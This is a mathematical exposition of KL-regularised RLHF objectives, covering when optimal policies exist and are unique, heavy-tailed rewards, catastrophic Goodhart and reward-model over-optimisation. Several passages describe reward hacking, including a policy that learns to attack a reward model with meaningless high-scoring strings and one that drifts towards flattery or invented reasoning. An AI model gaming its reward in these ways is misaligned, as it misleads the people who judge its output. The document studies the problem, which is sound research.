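A policy that respects the cap and has nearly the best expected reward must be close to the optimal policy π*. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that if its expected reward is within ε of the best, its divergence from π* is at most ε/β. They use this to explain why best-of-N sampling works so well. In that method, the reference model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, with no training. In the example, N = 2 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36. The expected reward is 1.11, compared with the best possible 1.13 at the same divergence of 0.14, and the policy is 0.012 nats from the optimal one. Yang and colleagues show that the gap per token vanishes for long responses if the tokens are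 independent and their rewards add up. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies the case where each token depends on earlier ones and the cap grows in proportion to the length of the response.

Yang and colleagues also state that the capped problem has a unique solution of the exponential form, without listing exceptions. There are three.

When the cap is zero, only the reference model is feasible, so it is the solution, but no finite β produces it unless all rewards are equal. The usual guarantee that a multiplier exists requires strict feasibility, meaning that some policy's distance is below the cap. The reference model meets this condition under any positive cap, but no policy can meet it when the cap is zero. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) treats the same mathematical problem, with weights on pieces of training text in place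 of response probabilities, and also has to handle the zero cap separately. Very small positive caps need large penalties. In the example, a cap of 0.003 needs a β of about 10, and a cap of 0.00003 needs about 100.

**A cap too loose to bind.** A cap of 1.61 nats is just large enough to allow the policy that always answers C. No policy has a higher expected reward, so raising the cap further doesn't change the solution, and the multiplier is zero. The penalised form only approaches this policy as β goes to zero. The capped solution is still unique when a single response has the highest reward, but it may not be when several tie. Suppose the rewards for A, B and C are 0, 2 and 2. B and C together have a reference probability of 0.5, so the cap stops binding at log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. At exactly that cap, the only solution gives B 60% and C 40%, in proportion to their reference probabilities. With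 a cap of 1 nat, any policy that gives B between about 22% and 94% and C the rest achieves the maximum expected reward of 2.

If every response has the same reward, every policy does equally well, so any policy within the cap is a solution. The penalised form returns the reference model for every β, even when a positive cap would allow other policies. This is the extreme case of a tie, in which the cap stops binding at a distance of zero.

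The penalised form has exactly one solution in all these cases, as long as β is positive. The floor problem also has exactly one solution whenever some policy meets the floor, because the divergence is strictly convex. When B and C tie and the floor is 2, that solution is the 60–40 split. In the original example, the solution is the reference model if the floor is 0.7 or less, and no policy can meet a floor above 2.

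### One cap for all prompts, or one for each

The KL divergence can be measured separately for each prompt or averaged over prompts. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) requires the policy to stay within the cap on every prompt. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) averages both the reward and the divergence over prompts, as the standard RLHF objective does.

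The averaged penalised problem splits into a separate problem for each prompt, all with the same β. A binding cap on the average divergence therefore leads to the same β for every prompt, while the divergence varies between prompts. If the cap instead applies to each prompt separately, the divergence is the same wherever the cap binds, but β generally differs between prompts, even though papers often use a single multiplier.

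Suppose two equally common prompts have the same reference probabilities. The rewards are 0, 1 and 2 for the first prompt and 0, 0.5 and 1 for the second.

| | β on each prompt | KL on each prompt | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average KL at most 0.203 | 1 and 1 | 0.32 and 0.08 | 0.932 |
| KL at most 0.203 on each prompt | 1.28 and 0.64 | 0.203 and 0.203 | 0.912 |

The averaged cap yields more reward because it lets the policy move further on the prompts where moving raises reward most. It also gives weaker protection, since an average of 0.2 nats would allow a policy to answer C every time on one prompt in nine if it copied the reference model on the other eight. The averaged cap also makes the relative scale of the scores on different prompts matter. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt still has no effect, but if the reward model spreads its scores more widely on poems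 than on proofs, the policy will move further on poems.

Pooling the responses across questions before measuring the distance weakens the constraint further. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* does this for a target distribution of opinions and notes that a policy can meet the constraint while being one-sided on every question, as long as the sides balance out overall.

### The reference model as a prior

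The formula for π* has the same shape as Bayes' rule, in which a posterior probability is a prior probability times a likelihood, divided by a normalising constant. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the formula is a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward, and π* as the posterior. On this view, training amounts to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a family of distributions for the member closest to it. This part of their argument is exact, because the identity above shows that maximising the penalised objective is the same as minimising KL(π ‖ π*).

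They maintain that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, optimising it alone would be undesirable, because the model would collapse onto the highest-scoring response, and a language model should represent a range of texts. The KL term prevents this collapse, and the Bayesian account gives a reason to include the term besides the fact that it works. This account also separates deciding which distribution is wanted from finding a way to sample from it. Fine-tuning is one way to sample, and filtering the output of the unchanged model is another. If a chatbot must never curse, for example, one can discard every response that contains a curse, and the remaining responses keep their relative probabilities.

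Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for the problem. They argue that maximising reward without the KL term makes the model collapse, while methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution work well even when they aren't reinforcement learning. The identity doesn't settle this, because both descriptions fit the same objective. Whether collapse is a fault is also disputable. Someone who wants the single best answer to a question has no use for variety, and someone who wants ten different poems could score the poems as a set. On that view, the KL term guards against flaws in the reward, and a developer with a perfect reward would drop it.

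### Is the reward really evidence?

A likelihood is the probability of observing something, so it can't exceed one. In their appendix, Korbak and colleagues therefore assume that rewards are never positive, and define an event O, "the response is optimal", whose probability given y is exp(r(y)). The assumption is not very restrictive if rewards have an upper limit, because subtracting the highest reward from all of them leaves the policy unchanged. In the example, the rewards become −2, −1 and 0, and the likelihoods 0.135, 0.368 and 1. One can simulate O by drawing a response from the reference model, keeping it with probability exp(r(y)), and otherwise drawing again. The kept responses follow π* exactly, and in the example it takes about 2.6 draws on average to get one.

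But here the formula defines the event, and nobody has observed anything. Sometimes the reward has a meaning of its own that makes the Bayesian reading literal. For example, if r(y) is the log probability that y is inoffensive and β = 1, the policy is the reference model conditioned on its output being inoffensive.

Bradley-Terry scores have a different meaning. The natural event to condition on would be that a labeler preferred the response to another one drawn from the reference model. In the example, this gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.355, 0.342 and 0.304, a much weaker update than π*'s 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, because one win against a random response is modest evidence of quality. A repeated contest does produce π*. In each round, a labeler who follows the Bradley-Terry model chooses between the current champion and a challenger drawn from the reference model, and the winner is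 champion for the next round. In the long run, the share of time that each response spends as champion is its probability under π* with β = 1.

Other values of β lack even this justification. Halving β squares the likelihood, which counts the same evidence twice. Pan and colleagues use β = 0.01, which takes the odds that people prefer one response over another and raises them to the hundredth power. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes β as setting the strength of the update, which becomes infinite when there is no penalty. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) more carefully calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood and the result a generalised Bayes update. These terms seem right, because the formula updates a prior but the developer decides how much the reward should count as evidence.

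The Bayesian reading gives no protection against a wrong reward either. Suppose the reward model scores A at 3 instead of 0. With β = 1, the policy then answers A 81% of the time, and its true expected reward is 0.31, less than half that of the untrained reference model. Its divergence is 0.24 nats, compared with 0.32 for the policy trained on correct scores, so any cap that allows the correctly trained policy would also allow this one. The prior protects best against errors on rare responses. A response with a reference probability of one in a million needs a score advantage of about 13.8·β to make up for its rarity. That advantage is hard to reach when β = 1 and easy when β = 0.01, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that the prior's protection can fail altogether when very large errors are common enough.

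Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that reward models are only proxies that a policy can exploit. Their separation of the two tasks at least shows that the fault lies in the target distribution, which better sampling only reproduces more faithfully. With this likelihood, a more thorough Bayesian treatment that allowed for uncertainty about the scores would be less cautious, so caution would have to come from somewhere else. If C's score is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the average of exp(r) is 11.4, compared with 7.4 for a certain score of 2, so the uncertainty alone makes C more attractive.

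Korbak and colleagues also mention that expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during RLHF training, which their account doesn't explain. The closed form explains part of this pattern. For large β, the gain in reward is about v/β and the divergence is about v/(2β²), where v is the variance of the reward under the reference model, so the gain is about √(2v·KL). In the example, where v = 0.61, this formula predicts a gain of 0.63 at β = 1, and the actual gain is 0.65. However, the formula describes the optimal policies for different values of β, and a training run may pass through other policies.

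### One best policy, many best networks

The uniqueness proof compares π* with every possible distribution, but training searches only those that the network can represent. The same identity shows that the best policy among these is the one with the smallest divergence from π*. If the network can represent π*, every global optimum computes π*, though different weights can produce it, as with a reward model. For example, a change in the weights that adds the same constant to every logit leaves the policy unchanged.

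Different weights can also agree on the training prompts and disagree elsewhere. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies policies of the form π₀(y)·exp(θ·φ(x, y))/Z, where φ is a fixed list of features and θ the weights to be learned, and assumes that the true reward is also linear in the features. If the features vary in every direction across the responses to the training prompts, then with enough prompts the true weights are very likely the only point in the region studied where the gradient is zero. If the features don't vary in some direction, the gradient is zero at many weights. All of these weights reach the same objective value on the training prompts, so gradient ascent has no bad local optimum, but nothing in training favours the true weights. On new prompts the loss shrinks roughly as one over the square root of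 the number of training prompts, provided that the part of the features not covered in training shrinks fast enough.

When the network can't represent π*, the best policy it can represent may not be unique. Suppose a response consists of two words, each "red" or "blue", and the reward is 4 if they match and 0 if they don't. The reference model gives all four combinations equal probability, and β = 1. The unrestricted solution is unique, with about 49% on "red red" and 49% on "blue blue". A model that must choose the two words independently can't produce that mixture, because choosing each word by a coin flip would give mismatched pairs half the time. It has two best policies, one that answers "red red" about 96% of the time and one that answers "blue blue" equally often. Both have the same objective value, but the model can't represent the policy halfway between them, so the convexity argument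 for uniqueness no longer applies.

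## When the regularised problem has no solution, or a misleading one

With three responses, the sum Z in the formula for the best policy is always finite. A language model with no limit on length can give infinitely many responses, and if their rewards have no upper limit either, Z can be infinite. The penalised problem then has no solution. In some other cases it has exactly one solution, but people would like that policy's responses less than the reference model's.

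### When Z is infinite

If Z is infinite, the objective has no upper limit. A policy that uses only responses with rewards of at most n, weighted in proportion to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β), has a penalised objective of β·log Z_n, where Z_n is the part of the sum that comes from those responses. As n rises, Z_n approaches Z and the objective grows without limit. If Z is finite, the best value is β·log Z and the usual formula gives the only solution, except possibly at the smallest β for which Z is finite. There, the formula's policy may have an infinite expected reward and an infinite divergence, which leaves the difference between the two undefined.

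In *Empirical Risk Minimization with Relative Entropy Regularization*, Perlaza, Bisson and colleagues (2022) minimise an expected loss plus λ times the KL divergence from a reference, where λ takes the place of β and the loss is never negative. They prove that if the reference is a probability distribution, a unique solution exists for every positive λ. The solution exists because the corresponding sum can't exceed one. Each term is a reference weight times exp(−loss/λ), this factor is at most one, and the weights add up to one.

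The guarantee fails if the reference has infinite total weight. Suppose it gives a weight of 1 to every response length n = 1, 2, 3, …, and the loss for length n is log n. The sum is then 1 + 2^(−1/λ) + 3^(−1/λ) + …, which is finite only if λ is below 1. Strengthening the regulariser by raising λ to 1 or more removes the solution, because spreading the policy over more and more lengths then lowers the penalty faster than it raises the loss. An entropy bonus on responses of unlimited length has this form, because with equal weights the penalty is minus the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability.

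The theorem applies to rewards that never exceed some limit c, with c − r as the loss, so the regularised problem has a solution for these rewards however low they go. Rewards without an upper limit must have a finite exponential moment, meaning that Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, is finite. If Z is finite for one β, it is finite for every larger β.

Suppose, for example, that rewards under the reference model are exponentially distributed with mean 1, so a response scores above t with probability e^(−t). Then Z is the integral of e^(−t)·e^(t/β), which equals β/(β − 1) if β is above 1 and is infinite otherwise. For β above 1, the best policy's rewards are also exponentially distributed, with mean β/(β − 1). This mean is 2 when β = 2 and 11 when β = 1.1, and there is no best policy when β = 1.

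Yet the problem has a solution under every finite cap on the divergence. A policy whose rewards are exponential with mean m has a divergence of m − 1 − log m, which takes every value from zero upwards as m rises from 1. Each positive cap therefore matches exactly one penalised solution, which is also the best policy under that cap. A cap of 0.5 nats gives a mean reward of 2.36 with a multiplier β of 1.74, and a cap of 5 nats gives 8.09 with a multiplier of 1.14. The multiplier stays above 1 however loose the cap is. In this example, a developer can reach any positive target divergence by adjusting β, but the penalised problem has no solution if β is fixed at 0.5.

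Researchers in finance had already studied these problems. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, ask how large a portfolio's expected loss could be if the true distribution of market conditions lay within a given KL divergence of the estimated one. This is the capped problem with the loss in place of the reward. The solution usually has the same exponential form, and they separately treat the "pathological cases" where it doesn't. *What's in a ball?* (2015) notes that the worst case for an exponential distribution is another exponential, as in the example above, and for a normal distribution it is another normal.

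A cap on the divergence does not always guarantee a solution, as it does in the exponential example. *Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models* (2015) proves that, for KL and many other divergences, a solution may exist for every cap or only for caps below some critical value. Suppose the density of rewards under the reference model is proportional to e^(−r)/r³ for rewards above 1, which gives a mean reward of 1.35. The penalised problem then has a solution only when β is at least 1. At β = 1 the best policy has a mean reward of 2 and a divergence of 0.48 nats. No penalised solution has a larger divergence, so 0.48 nats is the critical value. With a cap of 1 nat, policies can get arbitrarily close to a mean reward of 2.52 by moving an ever smaller amount of probability to ever higher rewards, but none reaches it.

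### Responses the reference model never gives

If the reference model gives a response zero probability, any policy that gives it a positive probability has an infinite divergence, which no cap allows and no reward can offset. Suppose the reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The best policy never answers C, even if C's reward is a million.

Lowering β doesn't help. Perlaza and colleagues show that, whatever the value of λ, the solution gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as the reference. They call a reference coherent if, for any positive margin, it gives positive probability to responses whose loss is within that margin of the lowest possible. As λ goes to zero, the solution concentrates on the best responses the reference can produce, which are the best overall only if the reference is coherent. In the example, the limit is a policy that always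 answers B.

Breuer and Csiszár raise a related objection to their own method. If the estimated distribution is continuous, a KL cap rules out every discrete alternative, even though the true distribution might well be discrete. They don't consider this serious in practice, since a continuous distribution can come close enough to a discrete one to give nearly the same expected loss. A language model's output layer never gives a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability can have much the same effect. If a developer fine-tunes on demonstrations that nearly all contain A, the reference probabilities might end up as 0.998 for A and 0.001 for each of the other two answers. With β = 1 and the usual rewards, the best policy then answers C 0.7% of the time, compared with 53% under the original reference model.

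The problem is more severe when actions are continuous, as in robotics. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studies reference policies that give a normal distribution over movements in each situation. If the policy and the reference have the same standard deviation σ and their means differ by 1, the divergence is 1/(2σ²), which is 0.5 nats when σ = 1, 50 nats when σ = 0.1 and 5,000 nats when σ = 0.01. The divergence is always finite, so the optimisation problem can still have a solution, but gradient-based training may not find it. The reference's contribution to the gradient also grows as 1/σ², so the updates become very large as σ shrinks.

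Rudner and colleagues found that a neural network reference fitted to demonstrations by maximum likelihood was too certain about situations that no demonstration covered. In their tests, its variance was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them, so the penalty was most severe where the reference had the least evidence. Setting a minimum variance stops the penalty from exploding, but the penalty still pulls the policy towards the poor movements that the reference predicts. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, worked better as the reference. With it, KL-regularised training did significantly better than the leading methods of the time on a range of simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

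### Rewards with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0, so the exponential distribution is light-tailed. If rewards under the reference model are heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every β, and a cap on the KL divergence doesn't help either.

If a response from the reference model has a reward above t with probability 1/t², for every t of at least 1, the mean reward is 2. A new model could raise the probability of exceeding some high threshold t to 10/t, while keeping the relative probabilities of responses unchanged within the group above the threshold and within the group below it. Responses above t have an average reward of 2t, so the mean rises by about (10/t)·2t = 20, however high the threshold is. The divergence from the reference model is roughly (10/t)·log(10t), which shrinks to zero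 as t grows.

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | Gain in mean reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 19.8 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 19.98 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 20.00 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 20.00 | 0.00015 |

Replacing 10 with a larger number gives a larger gain, again with a divergence that goes to zero. The best value is therefore infinite in the penalised form for every β and in the capped form for every positive cap. The floor problem fails differently. If the mean reward must be at least 10, policies can meet the floor with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, but only the reference model has zero divergence, and its mean reward is 2.

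| Rewards under the reference model | Penalised problem has a solution | Capped problem has a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Never above some limit | for every β > 0 | for every cap |
| Normal | for every β > 0 | for every cap |
| Exponential with mean 1 | for β > 1 | for every cap |
| Density proportional to e^(−r)/r³ | for β ≥ 1 | for caps up to 0.48 |
| Above t with probability 1/t² | never | only for a cap of zero |

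*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves in Theorem 1 that the construction works for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. Theorem 2 shows that for light tails, a limit on the divergence also limits the mean, and the possible gain goes to zero as the divergence does. Theorem 3 extends the first result from distributions of rewards to language models. The proof multiplies the probability of every response whose reward is above the threshold by one factor and that of every other response by another, so the divergence between the policies equals the divergence between their reward distributions. A model can produce the new distribution token by token, because the reward depends only on the finished text.

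The harm comes from the reward model's error, X, which is added to the response's true value, V, to give the proxy reward used in training, U = V + X. If V is light-tailed but the errors make U heavy-tailed, some policies have enormous expected U and almost no divergence from the reference model (Theorem 3). These policies gain almost nothing in V (Theorem 2). Expected U can therefore go to infinity while expected V approaches the reference model's. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

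Training doesn't have to reach such a policy. The problem has many policies with very high scores, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* acknowledges that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. True value could even rise along with the error. The paper argues for pessimism on the grounds that once a policy occasionally gives responses with a huge error, making the error larger raises the score more than improving the ordinary responses does.

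Theorem 4 gives the hopeful case. If the true value V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's expected V goes to infinity as β goes to zero. The optimal policy weights each response by exp((V + X)/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V. So at any given β the policy achieves exactly the same expected V as it would with a perfect reward model, but moves further from the reference model. The theorem needs lighter tails than its definition suggests. Exponential tails count as light, but with exponential rewards of mean 1 there is no optimal policy when β is 1 or less, so β can't go to zero.

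In Theorems 5 and 6, the KL penalty is replaced by a filter that keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds t. As t rises, the average true value V of the kept responses approaches the unfiltered average if the errors have a sufficiently heavy tail. It grows without bound if the errors are independent of V and their tail falls faster than every exponential. Heavy-tailed error is therefore also a problem for methods that don't use KL divergence.

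Theorems 4 to 6, the three about true value, assume that true value and error are independent. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives an example of what can happen when they aren't. Let the true value V be normal with variance 1. Let the error be normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. All the tails are light, and the error averages zero at each level of V. Yet almost all responses with a very high proxy reward have V between −1 and 1, so filtering can't push the average true value beyond 1. The average stays bounded even though the paper gives the wrong limit, which is 1 rather than 0 because a higher V within that range still makes it easier to pass the filter.

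One remedy is to limit the rewards, for example by clipping high scores. According to the paper, this can introduce a new error if true rewards are heavy-tailed, as financial returns are. For example, if a stock-trading agent's profits and losses are clipped, it has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

*Catastrophic Goodhart* tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 shorter sequences written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores and Starling's scores for the written text looked roughly normal, but the distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous. A separate search for high-scoring token sequences raised the score from an average of 0.33 to 2.24, but the Llama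 model's log-probability for the best sequence was about −1,340. A policy that produced that sequence 1% of the time would raise the expected reward by only about 0.02 and add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the Llama model.

These results suggest that ordinary reward models are light-tailed, but sampling can easily miss very rare responses. If one response in a million has an enormous score, a sample of 30,000 has only a 3% chance of containing it, whereas a policy in training can find it by following the gradient. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Finally, the theorems are about the error in the reward, and a light-tailed reward is only indirect evidence about that error.

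*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also reports that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test heavier tails, it raises the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeps the sign, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. It then trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the transformed scores with a KL penalty. Training on the original scores produced no clear collapse, but with the transformed scores the proxy reward generally kept climbing while the score from a stronger reward model not used in training rose and then collapsed.

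In the same work, heavy tails also arose without being built in. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy learned to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model that received the policy's raw token IDs without the prompt, which let the policy search for meaningless strings that score well. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a much heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the attacked model's score kept rising, while a separate reward model's score for the same text first rose and then fell. The setting is artificial, but the result makes the evidence from random sampling less reassuring, because an optimiser can find high-scoring outputs that random sampling may miss.

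Strictly speaking, no deployed language model can have a heavy-tailed reward, because it has a finite number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per response, there are about 10^4,700. There is therefore a highest score, Z is finite, and the penalised problem has exactly one solution for every β. The capped problem also has a solution, because the cap leaves a closed and bounded set of policies, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias show in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026).

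Even when rewards are bounded, a policy can gain a lot of reward with little divergence. If no reward in the 1/t² example could exceed a million, raising the chance of scoring above 10,000 to one in a thousand would still raise the average reward by 19.8, with a divergence of about 0.01 nats. The same problem arises with only four responses if a meaningless string D is added to A, B and C. D has a reference probability of one in a million, a true value of 0 and a score of 1,000. When β = 1, the best policy answers D practically every time. To keep D below half of the answers, β would have to be above 72. With so large a β, A, B and C keep almost exactly their reference proportions, so their correct scores have hardly any effect.

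A cap on divergence doesn't protect against D either. With correct scores, a cap of 0.32 nats gave an expected reward of 1.35. With D available, the best policy under the same cap uses nearly all the permitted divergence on D, answering D 3.4% of the time and otherwise staying very close to the reference model. Its expected score is about 35, but its expected true value is 0.68, slightly below the reference model's 0.70.

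### A unique solution can still be a bad one

Rewards need no heavy tail to mislead a policy. Suppose D instead has a score of 5 and a reference probability of 0.001, taken from C. Every value of β gives exactly one best policy:

| β | KL from reference | Expected score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| → ∞ | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 1.89 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 3.96 | 3.77 | 0.67 |
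| 0.3 | 6.80 | 4.97 | 0.02 |

The score rises all the way down the table, while the true value rises and then falls almost to zero. Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure it carefully. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements needed, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then trained policies on a proxy and measured the gold score.

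The gold score followed d·(a − b·d) for best-of-N sampling and d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the divergence and a and b depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, peak and fall. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula to samples of up to 1,000 responses, a divergence of about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000 responses, about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peaks, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

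Independent normal noise can't explain the fall. If the gold score is normally distributed and the proxy adds independent normal noise of the same variance, half of any increase in the proxy is real on average, so the gold score never goes down. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has some other distribution or something else causes the fall. Independent errors with heavy tails could bring the true value back down, as Theorem 5 shows. But the reward models tested in *Catastrophic Goodhart* looked light-tailed, so the paper favours the explanation that the error and the true value are dependent. It allows that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors. The table gives a small example of such dependence, since the response with the large error is also one of the worst.

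The pattern also appears in later work and in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and its relatives, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, although a quadratic in d fits about equally well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes longer answers, flattery and invented reasoning as complementary ways that policies widen the gap between proxy and true reward.

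How much the KL penalty helps is less clear. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given divergence, it raised the proxy score, as the theory predicts, but didn't measurably raise the gold score. Its effect was like that of stopping earlier, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained on an ordinary proxy do much better with a KL penalty than without one. These findings can both be true, because the penalty limits how far a policy moves, which matters a great deal late in a long run, but doesn't depend on whether the move is in a good direction. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) accordingly tries to steer training towards regions where the reward model is accurate, which it finds works better than a KL penalty in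 a range of experiments.

Aouad and colleagues ask how far a policy should be allowed to move, given the amount of preference data. In their theory, each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a cap of K nats on the policy's movement, no method can gain more than σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))), where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The log term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the rest. If p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. They recommend a cap of about log(pM), so doubling the data raises the recommended cap by only about 0.7 nats.

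The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. The highest gold score grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this explained 99% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line in M, but log M without the square root fit almost as well. The square root had a statistically significant advantage only for the larger proxies. The policies selected and reweighted existing responses and were not newly trained networks, and the gold model again stood in for people.

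Their proof also points to a case in which over-optimisation doesn't occur, where the proxy scores each response at its expected true reward given all the comparisons. A response gets only the average score if the comparisons provide no information about it. The policy's expected proxy reward then equals its expected true reward, so optimising harder can't lower the true reward on average. In the table, D is harmful because the reward model gives a rare string a score of 5 with no comparisons to support it.

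## How the choice of regulariser changes the solution

Reverse KL is the usual regulariser for keeping a policy close to its reference model. Forward KL, the chi-squared divergence and an entropy bonus are alternatives, and each gives a different best policy for the same rewards. The choice also affects how much a rare response with a very inaccurate score can distort the policy, and how much variety the best policy keeps.

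### Four formulas

The argument that gave the formula π₀·exp(r/β)/Z for reverse KL also applies to the other penalties. At an optimal policy, reward minus marginal penalty must be the same for every response with positive probability.

With forward KL, the developer maximises E[r] − β·KL(π₀ ‖ π). Raising π(y) reduces the penalty at the rate β·π₀(y)/π(y), so r(y) + β·π₀(y)/π(y) must equal some constant Λ for every response. Therefore

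π(y) = β·π₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)), with Λ above the highest reward

As Λ rises from the highest reward, the sum of these probabilities falls steadily from infinity to zero, so exactly one Λ makes them add up to one. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the solution has no closed form. In the running example with β = 1, Λ is about 2.353, so A gets 0.5/2.353 ≈ 0.21, B gets 0.3/1.353 ≈ 0.22 and C gets 0.2/0.353 ≈ 0.57.

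Perlaza and colleagues point out that a reverse-KL problem with a transformed loss has the same solution as the forward-KL problem. In terms of rewards, the transformation replaces r with −log(Λ − r) and sets the penalty weight to one. Here both reward gaps start at 1. The gap between A and B shrinks to 0.55, while the gap between the best response and the next best grows to 1.34. Forward KL therefore separates the best response sharply from the others but distinguishes less between A and B.

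The chi-squared divergence is the sum over y of π₀(y)·(π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)². Half of it nearly equals the reverse KL divergence when the policy has moved only slightly, so a penalty of β times half the divergence makes the values of β comparable. The solution is

π(y) = π₀(y)·(r(y) − ν)/β where r(y) is above ν, and zero elsewhere

The constant ν again makes the probabilities add up to one. If no response's probability has reached zero, the formula multiplies each reference probability by 1 + (r(y) − r̄)/β, where r̄ is the reference model's expected reward. With r̄ = 0.7 and β = 1, the factors are 0.3, 1.3 and 2.3, so the policy is (0.15, 0.39, 0.46). Penalising the whole divergence instead of half would give (0.325, 0.345, 0.33).

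An entropy bonus adds β times the policy's entropy to the expected reward. This is equivalent to a reverse-KL penalty whose reference model gives every response the same probability, so the solution is proportional to exp(r/β) and no longer depends on π₀. Losing π₀ is a serious problem for long text. Suppose that good answers have a reward of 1, all other strings have a reward of 0, and only one string in 10^1,000 is a good answer. Good answers then make up at least half of the best policy's output only if β is about 0.0004 or less.

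| Regulariser | Policy at β = 1 | Expected reward | Policy at β = 0.2 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.0001, 0.01, 0.99 | 1.99 |
| Forward KL | 0.21, 0.22, 0.57 | 1.35 | 0.05, 0.06, 0.89 | 1.84 |
| Half chi-squared | 0.15, 0.39, 0.46 | 1.31 | 0, 0, 1 | 2 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 1.58 | 0.00005, 0.01, 0.99 | 1.99 |

Reverse KL, forward KL and the entropy bonus keep some probability on every response for any positive β, but chi-squared can give a response zero probability. In the example, the probability of A reaches zero under chi-squared when β falls to 0.7, and that of B when β falls to 0.2.

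If the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, all four penalties are strictly convex, so there is at most one solution. Forward KL can have more than one solution when the reference model gives some responses zero probability. Suppose a fourth response has a reference probability of zero and a reward of 3. With β = 1, Λ is 3, the original responses get 52% between them, and the new one gets 48%. If two such responses tied at 3, any split of the 48% between them would be optimal. Reverse KL and chi-squared would give both responses zero probability.

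### The price of a rare response

If a policy moves 1% of its probability onto a response that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model, the forward KL divergence rises by 0.01, the reverse KL divergence by 0.08, and half the chi-squared divergence by 50. If the reference probability is one in a trillion, the increases are 0.01, 0.22 and 50 million. Forward KL barely changes as the reference probability falls, reverse KL grows logarithmically, and chi-squared grows in inverse proportion to that probability.

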